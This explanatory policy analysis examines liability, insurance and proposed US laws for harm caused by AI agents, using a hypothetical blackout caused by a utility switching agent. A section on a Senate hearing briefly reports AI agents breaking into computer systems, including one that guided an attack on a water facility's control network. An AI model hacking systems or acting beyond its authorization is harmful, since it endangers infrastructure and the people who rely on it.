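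Wildfire liability also reached the limit of what a utility could pay. Pacific Gas and Electric faced more than $30bn in claims from the 2017 and 2018 fires and went bankrupt in 2019. California has since created a fund of nearly $40bn, which policymakers now fear may be too small, according to Legal Planet's *$75k and a Dead Bird* (2026). Other western states are considering limits on what utilities owe. Stanford Law School's *The Laws That Hold Utilities Liable for Wildfires are Changing* (2025) warns that such limits could do more harm than good if states ignore the causes of the fires.

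There is little direct evidence about AI buyers. In interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), professionals in several fields described unclear liability as a reason not to use AI, and one described adopting it as "at your own peril". They were more willing to use it where mistakes mattered less. Interviews cannot measure the size of the effect, but they suggest that uncertainty about who is liable may affect the decision to buy before it affects how carefully anyone supervises the product.

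### Premiums, conditions and exclusions

An insurer can price that uncertainty. Suppose it agrees to cover the integrator for $10m of blackout claims. An untested agent with a 4 percent chance of a blackout would cost the insurer $0.4m a year on average, and a tested one $0.2m. The insurer could offer a discount of up to $0.2m for testing, but the integrator would decline because testing costs $0.4m. The discount is limited because premiums reflect only the liability that the law creates.

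Insurers can do more by making testing a condition of coverage than by offering a discount for it. If the insurer won't cover an untested agent and the distributor won't buy from an uninsured integrator, the integrator must test to keep its $2m-a-year contract. Malloy cites a 2019 study by the economist Judson Boomhower, which found that after Texas required oil and gas producers to carry insurance, production shifted toward larger companies with better environmental records.

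Insurance does not always reward safety work. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer hiring lawyers over safety engineers, because a frank investigation can create evidence of negligence. It finds signs of this in cyber insurance and predicts the same with AI. After a blackout, the distributor's lawyers might keep the report on the label confusion private, so other utilities would not learn from it.

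Insurers can also refuse to cover the risk. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for much of the US market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the broadest as removing cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to policies that cover finished products and completed work.

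The forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can "create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. This definition clearly covers a switching agent built on a language model but may not cover a program that forecasts demand, though an insurer could argue that a forecast is a response. The exclusions apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, a phrase that many American courts read broadly, so an insurer could rely on an exclusion even if a jury assigned only 15 percent of the fault to the developer.

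Insurance Journal reported that by July 2026 more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, but there seems to be no public count of how many policies contain the exclusions. In 2025, W. R. Berkley, a large US commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for any use of AI, intended for policies that cover company directors and professional mistakes.

One reason for caution is that a single flaw can produce many claims at once. If 20 utilities used the same model and each had $10m of cover, one faulty update could cost their insurers $200m in a day. The CrowdStrike update showed that one software fault can disrupt many companies at the same time.

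The effect on safety depends on who loses the insurance cover. A solvent distributor that has to pay its own claims has more reason to supervise the agent. An integrator with $3m in assets still risks only $3m, and injured people lose the policy that might have paid them. A distributor that requires its integrator to carry insurance should therefore check the policy's exclusions as well as its coverage limit.

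### What the policies would cover

Other types of insurance may still apply. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that cyber or property policies may cover business interruption involving AI. Fenwick, another law firm, explains that technology errors-and-omissions policies, which cover a vendor's professional mistakes, could cover software failures. It adds that insurers are replacing this implied cover with explicit terms, more often exclusions than promises to pay.

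| Policy | What it normally covers | Possible use after the blackout | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor's general liability | Other people's injuries and property damage | $9m | Exclusions for failure to supply and generative AI |
| Integrator's errors and omissions | Customers' financial losses from its mistakes | Distributor's claim, up to the $2m cap | Any AI exclusion; cover for injuries is often missing |
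| Distributor's cyber | Its own losses from an attack or, in some policies, a system failure | $1m | Policy may require an attack |
| Distributor's property | Damage to its own equipment and the resulting interruption | Probably nothing | No equipment was damaged |

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI risks. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has covered the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through the Lloyd's of London market for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American startup, audits AI agents against its own standard before insuring them.

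Performance cover may be a poor fit for a blackout. If tests showed that the agent made one mistake in 10,000 orders, and it had opened one wrong breaker in its first 10,000, it would have performed as expected. The distributor needs a policy that pays for the consequences of a single error, even when the agent's average error rate is low.

Insurers that specialize in utilities do not seem to have published the questions they ask about AI. To price coverage for the switching agent, an underwriter would need to know which breakers it can operate, whether a person approves its orders, who can disable that approval step, and how quickly staff can take over by hand. The inventory that New York now requires should contain much of this information.

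An operator that gives its insurer an inaccurate answer can lose its cover. In 2022 Travelers, a US insurer, sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers alleged that the company had overstated its use of multifactor authentication, a login check that needs more than a password. The company agreed to the cancellation. An insurer could make the same argument against a distributor that said a dispatcher approved every order when the approval step was already off.

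### Southwest Airlines and its insurer

Southwest Airlines, like United after the CrowdStrike update, turned to its own insurers when its computers failed in July 2016. The failure disrupted flights for three days and affected about 475,000 customers. The airline had several layers of insurance for such failures, including one from Liberty that covered up to $10m of losses above $50m. On a $55m loss, for example, Liberty would pay $5m.

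Liberty refused to pay, saying the covered losses never reached $50m. The dispute was largely over money Southwest had chosen to spend on its customers, such as refunds and discount codes. A trial judge ruled for Liberty, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2024.

Crowell & Moring's *Texas Federal Court Hands Cyber Policyholders Major Win* (2026) reports that the trial court ruled on 27 January 2026, after the case returned to it. The court held that costs Southwest "would not have incurred but for" the interruption means costs it would not have had without the interruption. That reading makes it easier to include spending the airline could have avoided by treating its customers worse.

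The court also let Southwest continue to argue that Liberty had acted in bad faith when it refused to pay. If Southwest proves this and that it qualifies for triple damages, Liberty could owe up to three times the policy benefits, or $30m on the full $10m. The court left some questions for trial, nearly ten years after the outage.

The ruling should help an operator whose AI system fails, provided the policy covers system failures and does not exclude AI. The operator would have to prove only the interruption and its costs. The distributor in the blackout would gain less than an airline, because its own costs are $1m and a policy like Southwest's does not cover customers' lost business.

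### When the insurer sues the vendor

After paying a claim, an insurer can usually take over its customer's right to sue whoever caused the loss. Lawyers call this subrogation. If the distributor's cyber policy has a $0.25m deductible (the part of a loss the customer bears), the insurer pays the other $0.75m of the distributor's $1m costs and can then sue the integrator for breach of contract in the distributor's place.

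An insurer gets no better claim than its customer had. If insurers had paid the distributor's whole $10m loss, the integrator's cap would still limit their recovery to $2m unless they proved gross negligence or another exception. Any insurer that paid United Airlines for the CrowdStrike outage would likewise be bound by United's contract with CrowdStrike.

The distributor can also unknowingly give up its insurer's right to sue the integrator. Many commercial contracts contain a waiver of subrogation, in which a customer gives up claims that its insurance covers. Insurers often accept a waiver signed before the loss, but a distributor that releases the integrator afterwards may forfeit its cover. An insurer also generally cannot sue a company it insures under the same policy, so adding the integrator to the distributor's policy could end the claim.

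Insurers of homes and shops would have a stronger claim against the developer because their customers never accepted a cap. If they had paid for $3m of the $4m in property damage, their claims would be worth ten times the developer's annual fee. They would still have to prove a duty and either negligence or a defect. If they could not, they would bear the $3m and probably raise premiums for households and shops, while the developer's costs stayed the same.

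## Laws and bills that would set the division by statute

Insurers, contracts and courts leave most of the loss from an outage with whoever first suffers it. A legislature could shift that loss by deciding who pays, for which harms, and whether the companies may agree to different terms.

In Washington, some people who oppose most other AI rules now support liability. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, consider existing liability law more effective than new regulation. Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Legal experts told Eastland that current law may be too weak for the job.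 Few precedents settle whether the developer or the user pays when an agent does damage.

### The AI LEAD Act

The broadest bill on the question is the *AI LEAD Act*, from Senators Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. The introduced text, the US Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), went to the Judiciary Committee in September 2025, and the full Senate does not appear to have voted on it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car and said parents can sue the maker if such a car injures their child.

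The bill would treat every AI system as a product, even one that only makes recommendations. That would end the American argument over whether software counts as a product. A claimant could sue a developer for careless design, poor warnings, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous. The developer would be liable for such a defect even if it had taken all possible care.

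A plaintiff who claims a design defect must normally show that a reasonable alternative design existed. But a court could infer a defect from the accident itself if such accidents ordinarily result from defects and nothing else fully explains this one. A court might do so when an AI agent opens the wrong breaker on a calm night, which could save an injured customer some of the $500,000 in expert costs.

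Both the integrator and the company behind the model would be "developers", because the term covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system. The electricity distributor would be a "deployer". A deployer is liable like a developer only if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it. Turning off the approval step was probably not a substantial modification, since the integrator built the step as a setting and so anticipated the change. Turning it off could be intentional misuse if the instructions required a person to approve each order. If the instructions didn't address approval, the intended use would depend on how the integrator marketed and distributed the agent.

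Carelessness alone would not make a deployer liable under the bill. A distributor that understaffed its control room but used the agent as intended could ask the federal court to dismiss it from the case, although customers could still try to sue it under state law.

The court would grant that request only if the developer was a party to the case and able to pay. If the developer is insolvent or out of the court's reach, the deployer may have to pay what the developer would have owed. The deployer could claim the money back afterwards, but that right is worth little against an insolvent company. Hay and Spier wanted manufacturers to cover what users cannot pay, and this rule does the reverse. A distributor would therefore have a strong reason to avoid an integrator with $3m in assets.

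The bill is less clear when both sides are at fault. Each is "jointly and severally liable", but only for "the portion of harm" that its own conduct caused, which sounds like several liability alone. The summary by sponsors Durbin and Hawley in *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* mentions joint and several liability without that limit, so courts would have to resolve the ambiguity.

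The biggest change from existing law is the definition of harm, which includes "financial or reputational injury" without requiring any physical injury or damage first. Read literally, this abolishes the economic loss rule for AI products, although a court could still reject remote claims for lack of proximate cause.

The bill is narrower on who can sue. Its findings mention harm to businesses, and it defines a claimant as any person, including a company, but it gives the right to sue only to individuals, classes of individuals and attorneys general. Suppose sole traders and other individuals lost $20m of the $90m in the hypothetical blackout. Their claims, the $5m of injuries and the $2m of damage to private property would total $27m, which is 90 years of the developer's fees. If courts let companies sue as well, the total could reach $99m. The $72m difference depends on a single word in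 the bill, which the sponsors should probably fix.

The parties could do much less to change the result by contract. A developer could not enforce any term that waives a deployer's rights, rules out a court or procedure, or "unreasonably limits liability" for harm the product caused. Compulsory arbitration looks vulnerable. A twelve-month cap might be too, but the bill does not define "unreasonably", and the integrator would point to courts that have upheld such caps between experienced companies. The ban does not mention indemnities, so a developer might still be able to require its customers to cover claims from outsiders.

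The bill would apply to any suit filed after enactment, even one over an earlier outage. States could keep stronger protections, and foreign developers would have to appoint a U.S. agent to receive lawsuits. A later Senate bill copies much of this scheme and adds a duty of care for chatbots, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

### Agents that hack

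On 30 September 2026, Hawley chaired a hearing on AI agents that break into computers. AI companies had recently disclosed several such incidents. Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security company Dragos testified that an AI model had guided an attacker into a water facility's control network and attempted more than 2,800 credential attacks, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

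Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes senators from both parties pressing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, wrote that liability into the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to 葉, anyone who runs an agent knowing that it will recklessly cause hacking damage would be liable. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

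Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced the bill. But a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, wrote that they planned to introduce it. There seems to have been no vote by early December.

The bill would not apply to the hypothetical blackout, because the distributor had authorized the agent to operate its breakers. It would matter in a case like Gaudette's if the attack had cut off a town's water. No cap would limit the water company's claim, but the company would have to show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonable.

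Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told senators that hacking law is a poor fit for AI because prosecutors must often prove intent, a standard written for people. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm urged strict liability for developers. In LaCasse's account, the proposal covers both developers and deployers, but only for deaths and serious physical injuries connected to an AI-related cyber incident.

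In October, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft called the CLAIM Act, which is meant to make it easier for outsiders to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

### Protection in return for disclosure

Other bills would reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect a developer from civil claims when a licensed professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, makes a mistake while using its product to serve a client. PYMNTS notes that the bill would override state liability rules for this kind of use. To qualify, the developer would have to publish its main design specifications and a model card, which describes how the model performs and where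 it fails. It would also have to update these documents within 30 days of finding a new material failure, and would lose the protection for recklessness, fraud or willful misconduct.

The reasoning is that a professional who knows a tool's limits is well placed to catch its errors and already carries malpractice insurance. That doesn't apply to a switching agent running without approval, because nobody was exercising professional judgment when the breaker opened, and few distribution dispatchers hold the kind of license the bill refers to. The developer would have a better case if a licensed engineer had used the model to draft a switching plan for the distributor and signed it without noticing that it named the wrong breaker. The engineer and the engineer's insurer would then have no claim against the developer, unless the developer had hidden the label fault.

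The Illinois bill SB 3444, from early 2026, would shield AI developers from liability for "critical harms" if their models cost more than $100m in computing to train. Critical harms are death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1bn in property damage. The harm would have to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or conduct by the model that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. It does not appear to have become law.

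A blackout with $4m of property damage is far below the threshold. Twenty such blackouts from one faulty update would still cause only $80m of property damage, although they might seriously injure 100 people. A developer could therefore owe damages for a medium-sized accident and nothing for a catastrophe. Supporters can say that no company could insure against or pay for the catastrophe anyway, and that the public at least gets the safety documents. But the protocol a company publishes to qualify for the shield can be weak.

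Congress might also override state law more generally. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft that would suspend state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and accept outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026).

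In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Neither proposal seems to have become law by early December.

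The effect of a federal preemption clause on outage claims would depend mostly on how it defined a state AI law. California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, is plainly a state AI law, while ordinary negligence law is not. A clause limited to AI-specific statutes would therefore leave most claims over the blackout intact. A clause worded like the airline statute that barred the CrowdStrike passengers' claims could block every claim over the blackout.

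### One company's insurance for everyone

When private companies began building nuclear power stations, suppliers such as Westinghouse feared that one accident could bankrupt them. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to 2065. The plant's operator must carry cover that protects anyone who might be liable, including the company that designed the reactor or sold a faulty valve. Victims can still sue the supplier, but the operator's cover pays the claim.

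US nuclear accident cover has two layers. Each site has $500m of liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes up to about $158m per reactor, in yearly payments of at most about $25m. With some 95 reactors, the two layers total more than $15bn. Nobody owes anything above that total, and Congress has promised to decide how to handle any remaining damage. After a serious enough release of radiation, the companies cannot defend themselves by proving that they were careful.

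The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 tested the first layer. In 1981 the insurers settled claims by people and businesses within 25 miles for $25m, including $20m for economic losses, the kind that outage victims rarely recover.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not have to insure against the worst accidents. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor, a small amount for a plant that earns hundreds of millions.

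A similar scheme for switching agents might require each distributor to hold $50m of cover. If a blackout cost more than that, a hundred distributors would each contribute up to $0.5m, bringing the total available to $100m. Each would therefore have a financial interest in the others' safety. Reactor operators set up a body to inspect one another's plants after Three Mile Island, and distributors with the same incentive might tell each other about the label confusion.

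The weakness is that the developer would owe nothing even if it had concealed its test results, because the cover that pays the victims also protects the developer. Reactor operators are large utilities with engineers who can inspect a valve, but a distributor cannot inspect a model in the same way.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Cristian Trout proposes making developers of the most advanced models strictly liable, up to a limit, for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Their liability would be exclusive, so nobody else would owe the victims anything, and developers would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, as they have in the nuclear industry, and presents the scheme as a supplement to regulation.

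The $100m blackout would probably not qualify. If it did, the developer would pay up to $9m, or more if the statute covered lost business, and the distributor that switched off the human check would owe its customers nothing. Making only the developer liable makes most sense when no user could have prevented what the model did. Here, the distributor might have prevented the blackout by paying for a dispatcher on the night shift.

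### The case for strict developer liability

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that courts or legislatures should treat training and deploying advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. Developers would then be liable without proof of fault. Unlike in product cases, claimants would not have to show a defect, so one wrong order in 10,000 would be enough for liability if it caused the harm.

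Weil's main objection to negligence, which extends Shavell's point about research, is that courts can hardly judge whether anyone yet knew how to make the model safe, or whether the developer should have released it at all. A developer that must pay for all the harm has to consider those questions itself.

Ordinary damages cannot deter an accident too large for anyone to pay for. Weil therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. If one in every 1,000 blackouts like the hypothetical one would spread across the country and cost $50bn, the harm that victims could never collect would average $50m per blackout. A court could add that $50m to the developer's damages for a small blackout. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance.

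The argument for strict liability has gained ground because such accidents seem closer. *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026) cites Axios reporting that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning for a major incident that might cut off "even power and water". Stanciuc quotes Weil's warning that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

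Kahn lists three drawbacks. Strict liability might not work, it could curtail open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses.

It might well fail, because bankruptcy limits what any company can lose and causation is hard to prove when the operator and the integrator also made mistakes. Weil proposes punitive damages and compulsory insurance to address the bankruptcy problem. They depend on a judge or jury estimating how much worse an accident could have been, and nobody has good data on that. The one-in-1,000 figure above is invented, and a real court would have little better to rely on. Still, an estimate that is wrong by half deters more than an estimate of zero, which is what damages for actual harm imply.

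A developer who gives a model away collects no fee, cannot see who uses it and cannot withdraw it. Even a small chance of a $9m judgment could end free releases, which would favor companies that sell access. The EU's exemption for non-commercial open-source software keeps open models available and still lets the victim sue the integrator. But the integrator may have only $3m, and the exemption removes pressure from the people best able to fix the model. The stand-in rule in the AI LEAD Act would help cover the shortfall because the distributor would have to pay if it could not make the developer answer the claim.

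If the developer must pay for blackouts either way, it may rationally move into its customers' business and sell the agent itself. It would then collect the distributor's $2m a year instead of the integrator's $0.3m, and decide whether anyone can turn off the approval step. Integrators would lose work, and utilities would have fewer suppliers to choose from.

This might improve safety, because one company would know both the model's weaknesses and the product's controls. The developer could also stay out of the business and charge more for unsupervised use. Competition authorities would have reason to watch, but the effect seems a weaker objection than the other two.

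Another reply to all three is to limit strict liability to injuries and deaths, as Ohm suggested for cyber incidents. That would leave the developer with $5m of the hypothetical loss.

### Compensation without blame

Some schemes pay victims without deciding who was at fault. The US vaccine program, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market, compensates people injured by listed vaccines. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease prevented, funds the program. Claimants must go to the program before they can sue the manufacturer.

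British electricity distributors owe customers a fixed payment when they take too long to restore power, normally more than 12 hours after an ordinary fault. Customers do not have to prove carelessness or the amount of their loss. The ten-hour blackout would be too short to qualify for a payment. Because the sum is fixed, a café that owns a generator receives the same payment as one that does not, so buying a generator still makes sense.

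A fund for AI-contributed outages could cover lost business, which tort law leaves out. If the chance of a $100m blackout is 1 percent a year, covering customers' losses would cost about $1m a year, or $5 a customer. At 4 percent, it would cost about $4m, or $20 a customer. A flat levy would give the distributor no incentive to improve safety. Charging $4m for an untested, unsupervised agent and $1m for a tested, supervised one would save the distributor $3m if it took both precautions, which would cost it $1.1m. The fund would have to check that the testing and supervision happened.

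### The blackout under each design

The table shows who pays before the companies claim against one another. It assumes that the distributor was grossly negligent, that the model and the agent were defective, and that victims collect from the suppliers where the statute allows it.

| Design | Customers and injured people | Distributor and its insurers | Integrator and developer | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
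| Existing law, with claims against the distributor only | $90m | $10m | $0 | None |
| AI LEAD Act, individuals only | $70m | $3m | $27m | None |
| AI LEAD Act, companies too | $0 | $1m | $99m | None |
| RISE Act, SB 3444 or AI Agent Accountability Act | $90m | $10m | $0 | None |
| Price-Anderson model | $90m | $10m | $0 | None |
| Trout's design, if it applied | $90m | $1m | $9m | None |
| Weil's design | $90m | $1m | $9m, plus punitive damages | None |
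| Fund covering all customers' losses | $0 | $1m | $0 | $99m |

Most of the designs leave customers with the $90m loss. Changing who is liable does not help a restaurant if the law still bars it from recovering an evening's lost profits. Congress has made an exception before. Under the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, fishing crews and hotel owners can claim lost profits from the company responsible for a spill, even if the oil touched nothing they own. The company is strictly liable up to a limit, which does not apply if it was grossly negligent, and a fund financed by a tax on oil pays claims that the company does not.

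The suppliers' share must also be at least $20m for testing an unsupervised agent to be worth its cost. Their share is too small in Trout's design, at $9m, but large enough under the narrow reading of the AI LEAD Act, at $27m, and in Weil's design with punitive damages, at $59m. None of the liability designs gives the distributor the $35m stake that would make supervision worth its cost, unless a court treated the disabled approval step as intentional misuse and let companies sue.
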